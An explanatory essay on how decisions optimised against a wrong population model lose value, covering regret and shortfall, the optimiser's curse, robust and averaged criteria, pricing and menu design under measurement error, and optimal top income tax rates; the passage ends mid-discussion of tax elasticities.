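# How optimised policies perform when their model of the population is wrong

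## What it means to optimise a policy for a population known only through a model

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation or to each person. Examples include a shop's price list, an income tax schedule, a hospital's rule for which patients get a drug, and the learned behaviour of a chat assistant. The people who choose policies can rarely try every candidate on the public, so they usually build a population model, which is a description of the people the policy will affect. They score the candidates against this model and adopt the one that scores best. The model can be a table of past sales, a statistical distribution fitted to survey answers, a simulator, or a panel of raters who represent everybody else.

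In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) calls the simplest version of this procedure as-if optimisation. The decision maker estimates a model, then takes the decision that would be best if the estimate were correct. Manski argues that when the model may be wrong, one should evaluate the decision in every state of the world that the decision maker thinks possible, including those the model leaves out.

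Misspecification is any difference between the population model and the real population that more data of the same kind would not remove. A seller who has watched ten customers may misjudge demand through bad luck, which a thousand more customers would correct. But if she only ever asks her regulars, she will misjudge the passers-by however many regulars she asks, and her model is misspecified. Statisticians often use a narrower definition. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, call a family of candidate distributions, such as all the bell curves, misspecified if no member of it equals the true distribution. The wider definition suits policies better because a seller who asks only her regulars might have a family that contains the true distribution and still settle on the wrong member.

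### Regret, shortfall and four ways to be wrong

V(policy, population) is the average value that a policy produces in a population. P is the real population, and M is the model of it. π is the policy that scores best on M, and π* is the policy that would be best for P. Two numbers measure the effect of the model's error.

Regret = V(π*, P) − V(π, P)

Shortfall = V(π, M) − V(π, P)

Regret is the value lost by not using the best policy for the actual population, and it is never negative. Shortfall is the value the model predicted for the chosen policy minus the value the policy delivered, so it is negative when the policy does better than predicted. In practice people notice shortfall, because it leaves them with less money than they budgeted. Regret is much harder to see, since nobody observes the revenue the shop would have earned at a price it did not charge.

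Other authors use these words differently. *Valuing Winners* (2026) lists three quantities that researchers have measured under the name "winner's curse", including regret.

The value V depends on what kinds of people there are, what the policy does to each kind, how they respond, and what those responses are worth. A model can be wrong about any of these, and a school cook planning the term's menus could run into all four errors in one year.

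In a covariate shift, the mix of people differs from the cook's model, but people of each kind respond as predicted. For example, this year's intake might have twice as many six-year-olds as last year's, but they eat what the cook expected. In a concept shift, people of a given kind respond differently from the model's prediction. Suppose a sandwich shop opens across the road and the sixteen-year-olds stop taking hot lunches, though there are as many of them as before.

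A policy can itself change the population, which is called a performative effect. If a school cook serves chips every day because pupils like them, after a term the pupils may eat little else. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (Chen and You, 2026) studies a classroom version. A teacher picks a seating chart to raise marks, but seating two pupils together changes how likely they are to become friends, and the friendship may then affect both pupils' marks. A chart optimised for the existing friendships doesn't account for how the chart will change them.

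Last, the cook may be wrong about what people want. The cook may take empty plates as a sign that people like the food, when in fact the teachers make everyone finish. This error is harder to catch than the others, because every prediction about behaviour can come true while the policy still serves the wrong goal. The choice of goal mattered in Chen and You's fitted model of Hungarian classrooms. The seating rule that maximised the number of friendships reduced weaker pupils' access to stronger friends, compared with random seating. A rule that aimed at access increased both access and the number of friendships.

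### A seller with the wrong demand curve

Suppose that at a price of p dollars, 100 − p people buy. The goods cost nothing to make, so the seller wants to maximise revenue, p(100 − p). The best price is 50 dollars, at which 50 people buy and revenue is 2,500 dollars. But the seller estimates demand from a survey in which people overstate what they would pay, so she believes that 100 − 0.8p people will buy. Surveying more people in the same way would not correct the error.

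Under her model, revenue at price p is p(100 − 0.8p), which peaks at a price of 62.50 dollars. She expects 50 buyers and 3,125 dollars in revenue at that price. In fact, an average of 37.5 people a day buy, and she earns 2,344 dollars. Her regret is 156 dollars, or 6.25% of the best possible revenue, and her shortfall is 781 dollars, a quarter of what she expected. If she had estimated the slope as 0.9 instead of 0.8, she would have charged 55.56 dollars, and her regret would have been about 1.2% and her shortfall about 11%.

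| Believed slope | Price charged | Revenue expected | Revenue earned | Regret (share of best revenue) | Shortfall (share of expected revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.00 | 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 62.50 | 3,125 | 2,344 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 55.56 | 2,778 | 2,469 | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 52.63 | 2,632 | 2,493 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.25 | 40.00 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 4% | −20% |

In the last two columns, if the seller overprices by a fraction e, her shortfall is a fraction e of the revenue she expected, and her regret is a fraction e² of the best possible revenue. A small pricing error may therefore produce an alarming shortfall but lose her very little revenue. In the bottom row, she thinks buyers are more sensitive to price than they are, so she charges too little. She earns more than she expected but still loses 4% of the best possible revenue.

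A forecast can also be wrong when regret is zero. If she had believed demand to be 120 − 1.2p, she would have charged the optimal price of 50, but her forecast would have been 500 dollars too high.

### Why regret shrinks faster than shortfall

The reason is that the curve of true revenue against price is flat at its peak, where its slope is zero. Suppose the model has a small error ε, here an error in the model's slope.

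The error moves the chosen price by a distance d roughly proportional to ε. Near a smooth maximum, where the slope is zero, moving a distance d lowers the objective by about half the curvature times d². Regret is therefore roughly proportional to ε². In the example, the curvature is 2 and regret is exactly d², so the seller who overprices by 12.5 loses 12.5², or 156.25.

Shortfall is the difference between believed and true revenue at the same price. At price p, believed revenue exceeds true revenue by 0.2p², because the believed demand curve is 0.2 too shallow. At 62.5, where believed revenue peaks, the gap is 781. Halving the error in the slope roughly halves the gap. This follows from the envelope theorem. When a quantity in the problem changes slightly, the best achievable value changes only by the direct effect, and re-optimising the decision adds nothing to first order. For policies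 that act over many steps, the simulation lemma gives a related bound on the gap between simulated and real value.

The square law also holds outside pricing. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves it for the standard engineering problem of steering a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. When a controller is designed as if the estimated dynamics were exact, its excess cost over the best controller scales with the square of the estimation error. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same scaling for a broad class of smooth problems in which the model's misspecification is small but still outweighs the sampling noise.

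Lan and colleagues also find that the direction of the error matters as well as its size. In some directions, the decision barely changes even when the true distribution is outside the model family. In one of their examples, the model assumes a bell curve but the true distribution is a skewed version of it. The statistician George Box advised scientists not to worry about "mice when there are tigers abroad", and for a decision maker the minor errors are those that don't change the choice.

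All of this requires three conditions, each of which can fail: the objective is smooth, the optimum is in the interior of the range of choices, and the error is small.

When a seller posts a price to a single buyer, revenue drops to zero if the price is even one cent above what the buyer will pay. If the revenue curve peaks at a kink, the loss grows in proportion to the error in the price. When the optimum is at the edge of the allowed range, a modelling error can be harmless or harmful. If a regulator capped the price at 40, the seller would charge 40 under both the true curve and the mistaken one, so a small error in the model would cost her nothing. But a wrong model can also push the choice to an edge when the true optimum is elsewhere.

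A model can be accurate on average over the doses in the data and still be useless at the one dose that the optimisation picks. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A treatment has a dose between 0 and 1, and its benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6 points out of 100. It predicts the greatest benefit at the full dose, so the analyst recommends that dose and expects a benefit of 99.5, but the actual benefit is zero.

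At the bottom of the range in the table above, the seller who believes the slope is 0.5 charges 100 and sells nothing. The percentage size of an error doesn't always show how much harm it can do, though. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, study an AI system that recommends diagnostic tests to a doctor, who learns how much weight each test deserves by seeing its results. In their simulations, perturbing the planner's inputs by up to 50% reduced performance by less than 20%. Wrongly assuming that test results are independent of one another can do far more harm. Under that assumption, the best plan recommends the same tests forever. If results are in fact correlated, even weakly, such a plan can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor, because the doctor never sees the results of an omitted test and so keeps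 misjudging its weight. This theorem takes the worst case over how people learn, so it gives little indication of how often such losses occur.

### The optimiser's curse

Optimisation also creates bias, even when the model's estimates are right on average. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose one whose value was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

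If ten options are equally good and each is estimated without bias but with random noise of one standard deviation, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard deviations on average. With three options the figure is 0.85. A decision maker who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Regret is zero because the options are equally good, so the whole loss is the shortfall between the estimated and true values.

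Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the overestimate of the winner, the option with the highest estimate, averages zero or more. The notes use the word "regret" for what is here called shortfall. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are fair.

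The optimizer's curse weakens, though slowly, as the options' true values move further apart, because the decision maker then picks the best one more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a column of figures that a faulty simulation had made too small. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

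Smith and Winkler propose starting with a prior, a probability distribution over how good such options usually are, and pulling each estimate towards it. If the true values of the options vary as much as the noise does, the correct adjustment is to halve each estimate's distance from the average. When all the estimates are equally noisy, this lowers the value predicted for the top option without changing the ranking. When some are noisier than others, it can also change which option is chosen, because the noisier estimates shrink more. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the decision maker would get the prior.

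Another common remedy is to choose the policy on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other half, so that lucky noise in the first half does not carry over. This corrects for noise but not for misspecification. In the dose example, both halves give the same wrong line even with unlimited data. Optimisation favours policies whose value the model overestimates, and the same kind of model fitted to a fresh sample overestimates the same policies.

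Bastani and colleagues looked for this mistake in 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. Each paper estimated a model, optimised a decision on it and reported the gain. Of these, 53 computed the gain from a model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model they had used to choose the policy. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicts accurately.

To see how large a false gain could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, a problem where several countries already use such algorithms. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in published studies. The simulation does not show that the real programmes fail, and after Bastani and colleagues shared the critique privately, one of the teams behind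 those studies established gains by a method that needs no model of what would have happened. When past assignment was random, researchers can do this by keeping only the people who received what the new policy would have given them, and weighting them to represent everyone. These estimates get very noisy when there are many possible actions, which is a large part of why people use models.

Another response to a model known to be wrong is to fit it differently. The usual method picks the parameters that make the data most probable, while the alternative picks those that lead to the best decisions on the data. Given real sales at many prices, the mistaken seller would choose whichever slope led her to charge the most profitable price, even if it made her forecasts at other prices worse. Elmachtoub and colleagues find that fitting to the decision gives lower regret when the model is clearly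 misspecified, but that the usual method can do better when the model is nearly right, because it uses the data more efficiently. Choosing between them therefore requires judging how wrong the model is.

### Worst case or average

A decision maker can also account for doubt about the model when choosing a policy. Robust optimisation does this by choosing the policy π with the highest worst-case value, min V(π, Q), over a set of plausible population models Q. This uncertainty set usually contains all the models within a stated distance of the fitted one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), uses the term "ambiguity set" when the members are probability distributions. When the distance is a divergence, the worst case reduces to a compact formula.

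In the older alternative, the decision maker assigns a prior probability to each candidate model and picks the policy with the best average value under that prior. Manski considers a third criterion, minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the seller knows only that the slope lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The steepest slope is the worst for her at any price, so the robust price is the best price for a slope of 1.2. If she instead puts a uniform prior on that range, only the average slope of 1 matters, and she charges 50.

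| Criterion | Price | Revenue at slope 0.8 | Revenue at slope 1 | Revenue at slope 1.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 41.67 | 2,778 | 2,431 | 2,083 | 347 |
| Best average | 50.00 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 125 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 51.03 | 3,020 | 2,499 | 1,978 | 105 |

The robust price earns her 83 dollars more than the averaging price if the slope is 1.2, but 69 less if it is 1 and 222 less if it is 0.8. In return, she is guaranteed at least 2,083 dollars as long as the true slope lies in the set. Kuhn and colleagues note that focusing only on the worst case can make robust choices too conservative for practical use. Averaging avoids that problem but needs a prior, which can also be misspecified. If she could be sure that extreme slopes were rare, she should average. If one bad year would close the shop, the guarantee is probably worth having.

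The guarantee may fail if the true population lies outside the set of models. Manski observes that researchers often start from a model with strong assumptions and relax them only modestly, without claiming that the larger set covers everything they consider possible. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a criterion for decision makers who suspect that none of their models is correct. It takes the worst case over all probability distributions, but adds a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the nearest trusted model, so that distant ones count for little. An infinite weight on the penalty gives the plain worst case over the trusted models, and a lower weight makes the choice more cautious. The weight reflects how much the decision maker fears that the models are wrong, and data alone do not determine it.

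## Prices set for buyers whose valuations were measured slightly wrong

Suppose a shop's data show that every buyer values an item at exactly 10 dollars, so the shop charges 10. If the buyers really value it at 9.99, a tenth of one per cent less, nobody buys and the shop earns nothing. At 9.90 it would have earned 9.90 from each buyer.

The square law from the previous section fails here because each buyer's payment drops to zero once the price passes the buyer's valuation. When valuations are well spread out, a small price rise loses only a few buyers and revenue changes smoothly, which is why the seller facing the demand curve 100 − p lost so little. But when many buyers have nearly the same valuation, a price slightly above it loses them all, and revenue falls sharply.

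The best price for a list of valuations always equals one of them, because a seller whose price fell between two valuations could raise it to the higher one without losing a sale. At least one buyer in the model is therefore indifferent between buying and leaving. In the shop's data, all the buyers are indifferent, because they all value the item at 10 and the price is 10. If they really valued it at 9.99, the shop would lose every sale, whereas at 10.01 it would miss out on only one cent per buyer.

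### Three ways to measure a small error

*Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) analyses how much a small error in past data can worsen decisions in three standard business problems. (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual assumption that past and future data come from the same source.) The decision maker has a record of past outcomes, such as the valuations of earlier buyers. These outcomes may come from different populations, but each population lies within a distance ε of the future one. The paper measures a decision rule's regret in the worst case over all populations that fit this description.

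They then let the record grow without limit and prove that, under mild conditions, the regret is no larger than if the past had been a single population that the decision maker knew perfectly. With no sampling noise left, the remaining regret comes only from misspecification.

The size of that cost depends on which of three measures of distance one uses. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap between the two populations in the share of buyers whose valuations fall below any one threshold. The total variation distance is the largest gap in the share whose valuations fall in any one set, which equals the share of buyers one would have to replace to turn one population into the other. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount, in dollars, by which valuations have to move to turn one population into the other. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it treats a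 distribution as a pile of earth to be moved.

| Change to the population | Kolmogorov | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every valuation falls from 10 to 9.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One buyer in 100 falls from 10 to 0, the rest stay at 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Valuations spread evenly from 0 to 10 get rounded to the nearest cent | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0025 |

The first two distances cannot exceed 1, so by those measures the shop's one-cent error is the largest possible. Only the Wasserstein distance is small for this error. It suits data in which every measurement is slightly off, whereas total variation suits data in which most entries are right and a few are junk.

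### Stocking, pricing and renting skis

In the newsvendor problem, a seller chooses how many newspapers to stock before knowing demand, and pays a fixed cost for every copy left unsold or short. In the pricing problem, she sets one price for buyers whose valuations she does not know. In the ski-rental problem, a skier who does not know how long the trip will last pays 1 a day to rent skis and can buy them at any point for a fixed sum. Besbes and colleagues compare the rule that picks whatever would have done best on the past data with the best possible rule designed with knowledge of ε and the type of distance. In their results, M is the largest possible demand, valuation or trip length, and the table leaves out constant factors.

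| Problem | Rule | Regret, Kolmogorov or total variation | Regret, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | Optimise on past data | Mε | ε |
| Newsvendor | Best possible | Mε | ε |
| Pricing | Optimise on past data | Mε | M |
| Pricing | Best possible | Mε | √(Mε) |
| Ski rental | Optimise on past data | Mε | does not shrink with ε |
| Ski rental | Best possible | ε, up to a logarithmic factor | √ε |

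For the newsvendor, optimising on past data is rate-optimal, meaning that no other rule can beat it by more than a constant factor. This is because its regret is at most twice the largest change that the error can make to the value of any fixed decision. If demand turns out one copy lower than the data suggested, the seller has one more unsold copy, so a small error loses the seller little money.

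A fixed price has no such protection against small movements in valuations. Besbes and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of optimising on past data is M, for any Wasserstein distance above zero and any amount of data. Their proof uses a larger version of the shop's problem, in which everyone values the item at slightly less than M and the data put everyone slightly higher. Under the other two distances the same rule does well, because an error of size ε changes the share of people who would buy at any given price by at most ε, and each sale brings in at most M.

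Ski rental goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose skis cost 1 a day to rent and 20 to buy, and half of all trips last five days while the other half last a hundred. Buying at once costs 20 and never buying costs 52.50 on average, so the best plan is to rent for five days and then buy, at an average cost of 15. If the short trips really last a few minutes longer than five days, the skier buys skis on every trip and pays 25 each time. Waiting slightly longer before buying brings the average cost back to about 15. The table also shows that optimising on past data has a weakness under the other two distances. If never buying is the best plan on that data, a small share of unexpectedly long trips can be very expensive, and capping the number of rental days removes most of that cost.

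### How far to lower the price

When valuations are measured slightly wrong, the remedy is to charge a little less than the price that looks best, which is known as shading. The seller must choose how much less to charge, knowing only that the valuations in the data are off by ε on average.

Call the best price for the data p, and suppose the seller charges p − δ. Consider a buyer who would buy at p according to the data but who in reality refuses p − δ. The data must have overstated this buyer's valuation by more than δ. Since the average error is only ε, at most a share ε/δ of buyers can have errors that large. Each lost buyer costs at most M, and every buyer who stays pays δ less than planned. So per buyer:

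actual revenue ≥ revenue promised by the data − δ − Mε/δ

A small discount loses too many buyers, and a large one gives up too much revenue on each sale. The total loss is smallest at δ = √(Mε), where the two losses are equal and sum to 2√(Mε).

This bounds only the shortfall, the amount by which actual revenue falls below the revenue predicted from the data. Regret, the amount by which actual revenue falls below the true optimum, can be bounded by applying the same step in the other direction. If the truly best price is lowered by √(Mε), the same counting argument shows that it would earn at least the true optimum minus 2√(Mε) on the data. The price p earns at least as much there, because it is the best price on the data. Its predicted revenue is therefore at most 2√(Mε) below the true optimum, and its actual revenue is at most another 2√(Mε) below that, so regret is at most 4√(Mε).

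No pricing rule can guarantee a loss smaller than some constant multiple of √(Mε). In one population, everyone values the item at M/2. In another, a share 2√(ε/M) of the buyers value it at √(Mε)/2 less. The average difference is exactly ε, so a seller whose data match the first population cannot rule out the second. If she charges M/2 and the second population is the true one, she loses the buyers with lower valuations. If she charges the lower price and the first is the true one, she charges everyone too little. Either mistake reduces her revenue by √(Mε)/2 compared with the best price.

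For the shop, with M = 10 and an average error of one cent, the formula recommends a discount of 32 cents. The shop needed less, since every buyer's valuation was off by exactly one cent. But an average error of one cent could also come from one buyer in 32 being off by 32 cents, and the discount has to be large enough for both cases. The bound on regret also shrinks slowly, falling only by a factor of 10 when the measurement error falls by a factor of 100. In a smooth problem, regret would fall by a factor of 10,000.

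Shading the price loses revenue if the valuations were measured correctly. The table below assumes 100 buyers with valuations of up to about 100 dollars, and a seller who allows for an average error of one dollar and so shades the price by 10 dollars.

| Real buyers | Data | Revenue at the price that looks best | Revenue after shading | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All value the item at 50 | One dollar too high | 0 | 4,100 | 5,000 |
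| All value the item at 50 | Correct | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Valuations spread evenly from 0 to 100 | One dollar too high | 2,500 | 2,410 | 2,500 |
| Valuations spread evenly from 0 to 100 | Correct | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,500 |

A seller with good reason to think that valuations are spread out should barely shade the price, because the worst case requires many buyers with the same valuation. Shading also depends on knowing what kind of error to expect. If the problem is a few junk entries, as total variation assumes, shading by √(Mε) can lose more than plain optimisation does. With M = 10 and one entry in a hundred wrong, plain optimisation loses at most 20 cents per buyer, while shading alone loses about 32. Besbes and colleagues leave open whether any rule does well when the size and kind of the error are unknown, and they leave testing their rules on real data to later work.

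### Menus, and buyers who switch to a distant item

Most sellers offer more than one thing, and a buyer who finds one item slightly too expensive may choose another instead of leaving. *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) shows that such switching can make small errors costly in a way that a general price cut does not repair. This account follows the fuller argument in an earlier version, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010).

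The seller has a model with a limited number of typical customers. Real customers resemble these but don't match them exactly. All she knows about the error is an upper limit on how far the model can misjudge anyone's valuation of any item.

Small errors in measured valuations cause trouble because, in an optimal menu, the seller raises the price of each item until its intended buyer is just about to switch to another item or leave. Economists call this limit on the price an incentive constraint. Often the buyer would switch to a similar item at a similar price, which costs the seller little. But when customers differ in several ways at once, the buyer may switch to a very different and much less profitable item.

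Their proof uses a generic item and a range of personalised ones, like a tailor's plain coats and coats cut to size. Half of the tailor's customers want only a plain coat, which they value at 100 dollars. The others also value a plain coat at 100 dollars, but would pay more for one cut to their size. Sizes run from 0 to 1, and a customer of size x values a perfect fit at 100 + 40x dollars, less 80 times any difference between the coat's size and x. Coats cost nothing to make. A tailor who knew every customer's size would charge each of them what the coat was worth to them and earn 110 dollars per customer on average.

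Now suppose the tailor's model has a typical customer at every hundredth of the size range, and the tailor cuts and prices coats for those customers. The coat of size 0.50 costs 120 dollars. A customer of size 0.502 values it at 119.92, eight cents less than its price, and buys the plain coat instead, so the tailor loses 20 dollars of revenue. The same happens with everyone who does not exactly match a typical customer, so revenue falls to 100 dollars per customer. Cutting a thousand sizes, or a million, does not help, because the tailor still prices each tailored coat at the most its typical customer would pay.

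Taking a dollar off every coat does not help either, because the customer saves the same dollar on the plain coat, so the comparison between the two coats does not change. The tailor needs to make the expensive coats relatively more attractive, and the profit-participation mechanism of Madarász and Prat does this. She computes the best menu as if her model were right, then gives the buyer a fixed share τ of the profit she would have made on each item. With a share of 2%, the plain coat costs 98 dollars and the tailored one 117.60. The customer of size 0.502 is 2 dollars ahead with the plain coat and 2.32 dollars ahead with the tailored one, and so buys the tailored one. Average revenue is about 107 dollars.

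The general argument compares a real buyer with the typical customer nearest to her. Money is measured as a fraction of the largest profit any sale could bring, and e is the largest possible error in the model's valuations. The typical customer chose item A at the original prices, and the real buyer chooses item B at the discounted ones.

1. The two people's valuations of A differ by at most e, and so do their valuations of B. Their preference for one item over the other therefore differs by at most 2e.
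2. The typical customer liked A at least as well as B before the discounts, and the real buyer likes B at least as well as A after them. This is possible only if B's discount was at least A's discount minus 2e.
3. Each discount is τ times the item's profit. So the profit on B is at least the profit on A minus 2e/τ.
4. The seller also gives away a share τ of the profit, so her total loss is at most τ + 2e/τ. The best choice is τ = √(2e), which limits the loss to 2√(2e).

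As with a single price, this bounds the shortfall. Applying the step again to the truly best menu bounds the regret by 4√(2e).

Step 3 needs profit sharing. If the seller takes the same amount off every item, the discounts on A and B are equal, and step 2 reduces to the statement that zero is at least −2e. That is true of any B, however unprofitable, so nothing limits what the seller loses when the buyer switches. Madarász and Prat prove a more general result about repairs that start from the model's best menu and then adjust each price by a formula. If the discounts in such a repair do not rise with profit, there are cases in which the loss stays large however good the model becomes. Their theorem does not rule out methods that start from something other than the model's best menu, or better methods in narrower problems where buyers switch only to neighbouring items.

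If the model is right, the seller gives up only the share τ, because by step 3 with no error, buyers switch only to items that are at least as profitable. The tailor would earn 107.80 instead of 110. The share and the bound on regret both rise quickly as the model gets worse. If the model can misjudge valuations by 0.02% of the largest profit, the share is 2% and the bound is 8%. At 0.5%, the share is 10% and the bound is 40%, which is a weak guarantee.

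When goods cost nothing to make, sharing profit amounts to cutting every price by the same percentage. Hart and Nisan (2025), in *The Root of Revenue Continuity*, prove that this cut limits the revenue lost on any menu, for any number of goods, when the real population is within a small Wasserstein distance of the model. Madarász and Prat need every buyer to be close to a typical customer, whereas Hart and Nisan allow a few buyers to be badly misjudged as long as the average error is small. Their bound has the same form as the one for a single price, 4√(Mε), but M now limits the seller's revenue, so valuations need no upper limit. If the model predicts revenue of 10 and the distance is 0.01, the discount is about 3.2%, and the seller loses the same share of revenue if the model was right.

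When a good costs something to make, taking a percentage off the price is different from giving the buyer the same percentage of the profit. If an item sells for 100 and costs 95 to make, a 10% price cut lowers the price to 90, which is a loss, while sharing 10% of the profit lowers it only to 99.50.

### When the seller does not know how wrong the data are

All of these discounts require a limit on the error. Prasad, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auctions with Price Predictions*, ask what a seller can guarantee without that limit. The seller has unlimited copies of an item, a group of bidders, and a prediction of the best single price. The prediction may be exactly right or completely wrong.

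The seller can always ignore the prediction. With two bidders, for instance, she can set each one's price at the other's bid. Neither can gain by lying, because their own bid doesn't affect their price, and she earns at least half of what she would from the best single price at which both would buy. The fraction guaranteed by the best auction of this kind falls as bidders are added, to about 41%.

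The simplest way to combine the predicted price with the auction is to choose between them by tossing a weighted coin. With an even coin and many bidders, the seller earns at least half of the best single-price revenue when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, she earns about a fifth of the best revenue from a price at which at least two people buy. Prasad and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can improve one of these guarantees without weakening the other.

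But those two guarantees cover only a perfect prediction and an arbitrary one. An auction that gets the most out of both offers no extra protection when the prediction is slightly too high. Prasad and colleagues show that a seller must give up some of those guarantees to protect against overestimates, which she can do by charging a random fraction of the predicted price. If she doesn't use the fallback auction and draws her discount from the distribution they recommend, with an average of 10%, she is guaranteed 90% of the best revenue when the prediction is exact, 82% when it is 1% too high and 38% when it is 10% too high.

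A fixed discount of 10% would guarantee at least 90% of the best revenue for any overestimate of up to 11%, but nothing for larger overestimates. Both discounts cost the seller up to 10% when the prediction is right. The fixed discount is therefore better for a seller who is confident that the error is below 11%, and the random one for a seller who has no such limit in mind.

In *Randomly Wrong Signals*, Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025) study a different kind of error. A machine-learning system's prediction of each buyer's valuation is usually exactly right but sometimes unrelated to the buyer, and the seller cannot tell which predictions are wrong. She knows how often they are wrong and how valuations are distributed, so she can maximise average revenue rather than worst-case revenue.

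Suppose that valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and that the system's predictions are wrong 60% of the time. If it predicts less than about $17, the seller should ignore the prediction and charge $50, the best price without one. Between $17 and $83, she should charge the predicted amount. Above $83, she should charge $83 in case the prediction is wrong, which costs her $17 when a buyer values the item at $100. For some other distributions, she should follow the prediction again when it is very high.

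Here the seller charges exactly the predicted valuation in the middle range, because correct predictions are exact. With ordinary measurement noise, she would instead adjust her price smoothly towards the one she would charge without a prediction. Lobel and colleagues find in simulations that the pattern of ignoring, following and capping predictions survives when they add some of this noise.

In simulated auctions with several bidders, the seller sets a minimum price for each bidder, discards anyone who bids below it, and sells to the highest remaining bidder. Using each prediction as that bidder's minimum price works poorly when a few buyers have very high valuations. Minimum prices that allow for the possibility that a prediction is nonsense earn 15% to 20% more in those cases, and typically at least 97% of what the best auction would earn if the seller had to reveal her predictions.

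## Income tax schedules when the distribution of earning ability is uncertain

A government setting an income tax faces much the same problem as a seller designing a menu. Each item on the government's menu is a level of income and the pay left after tax. The government would like to take more from people who could earn a lot, but it sees only what they do earn. A surgeon who finds the tax on her income too high can cut her hours, earn what a nurse earns and pay a nurse's tax.

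The economist James Mirrlees set out this problem in 1971. In the standard version, a person with earning ability z who works n hours earns zn and pays the tax T(zn). People choose their hours by weighing take-home pay against effort. The government chooses the schedule T to maximise a measure of welfare, which usually gives an extra dollar more weight when a poor person gets it. The tax must raise enough to pay for the transfers.

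To find the best schedule, the government must know how many people are at each level of ability and how strongly they cut back on work when the marginal rate (the rate on the next dollar earned) rises. Mirrlees assumed it knows both, but in practice it takes both from a population model. A wrong count of people at each ability is a covariate shift, and a wrong estimate of their response is a concept shift.

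### The top rate and its two uncertain numbers

Suppose the government wants as much revenue as it can get from its highest earners, because it gives almost no weight to an extra dollar in their hands. It taxes income above a threshold K at a rate t, and the people above K earn A on average. It considers raising t by one percentage point.

1. If nobody changed their behaviour, the government would gain 0.01 × (A − K) per person.
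2. But people now keep less of each extra dollar, so they earn less. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage by which income falls when the share people keep, 1 − t, falls by 1%. Average income therefore falls by e × A × 0.01/(1 − t), and the government loses t times that amount.
3. At the best rate the gain equals the loss, so A − K = e × A × t/(1 − t).

The highest incomes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the average income above any high threshold is a fixed multiple of the threshold. The number a = A/(A − K) describes how thin this upper tail is. If a is 1.5, people who earn over a million dollars earn three million on average, and if a is 2, they earn two million. Putting a into the equation gives the top rate:

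t = 1/(1 + a·e)

| | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| a = 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez gave 73% as their mid-range estimate in 2011, as *Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity* (Bhandari, Borovička and Yao, 2025) notes. Both inputs are uncertain. The upper tail of American incomes thickened between 1966 and 2015, and economists disagree even more about e. *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness* (Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl, 2020) collects some of the published views. Diamond and Saez call 0.57 a conservative upper bound, while a model by Charles Jones, in which taxes also discourage new ideas, implies values as high as 2.36. With a at 1.5, these values give top rates of 54% and 22%. Most studies follow taxpayers for only a few years after a reform, which is too short to show how taxes affect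 people's schooling or choice of career.

The revenue lost by getting e wrong depends on how revenue varies with the rate. If e is constant and the tail is Pareto, revenue from the top bracket is proportional to t(1 − t)^(ae). Suppose the present top rate is 40%, a is 1.5 and e is really 0.5, but the government believes it is 0.25. The government raises the rate to 73% and expects 35% more revenue from the top bracket, but gets less than 1% more. The best rate, 57%, would have raised 11% more than the present rate. The government's regret is 9% of the best possible revenue, and its shortfall is 26% of the revenue it expected. If it instead believes e is 0.5 when it is really 0.25, it charges 57% when 73% is best. Its regret is then 7%, and revenue is 13% higher than forecast.

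### Averaging over what economists believe

Lockwood and colleagues put a prior on the elasticity e and chose the schedule with the highest average welfare. To get the probabilities, they asked nine public finance economists to divide 100% among six ranges for the long-run elasticity in the United States. On average, the nine gave 34% to the range from 0.3 to 0.5 and 12% to values above 1. The mean elasticity was 0.57. For each elasticity, Lockwood and colleagues then worked out which distribution of ability would produce today's incomes under today's taxes.

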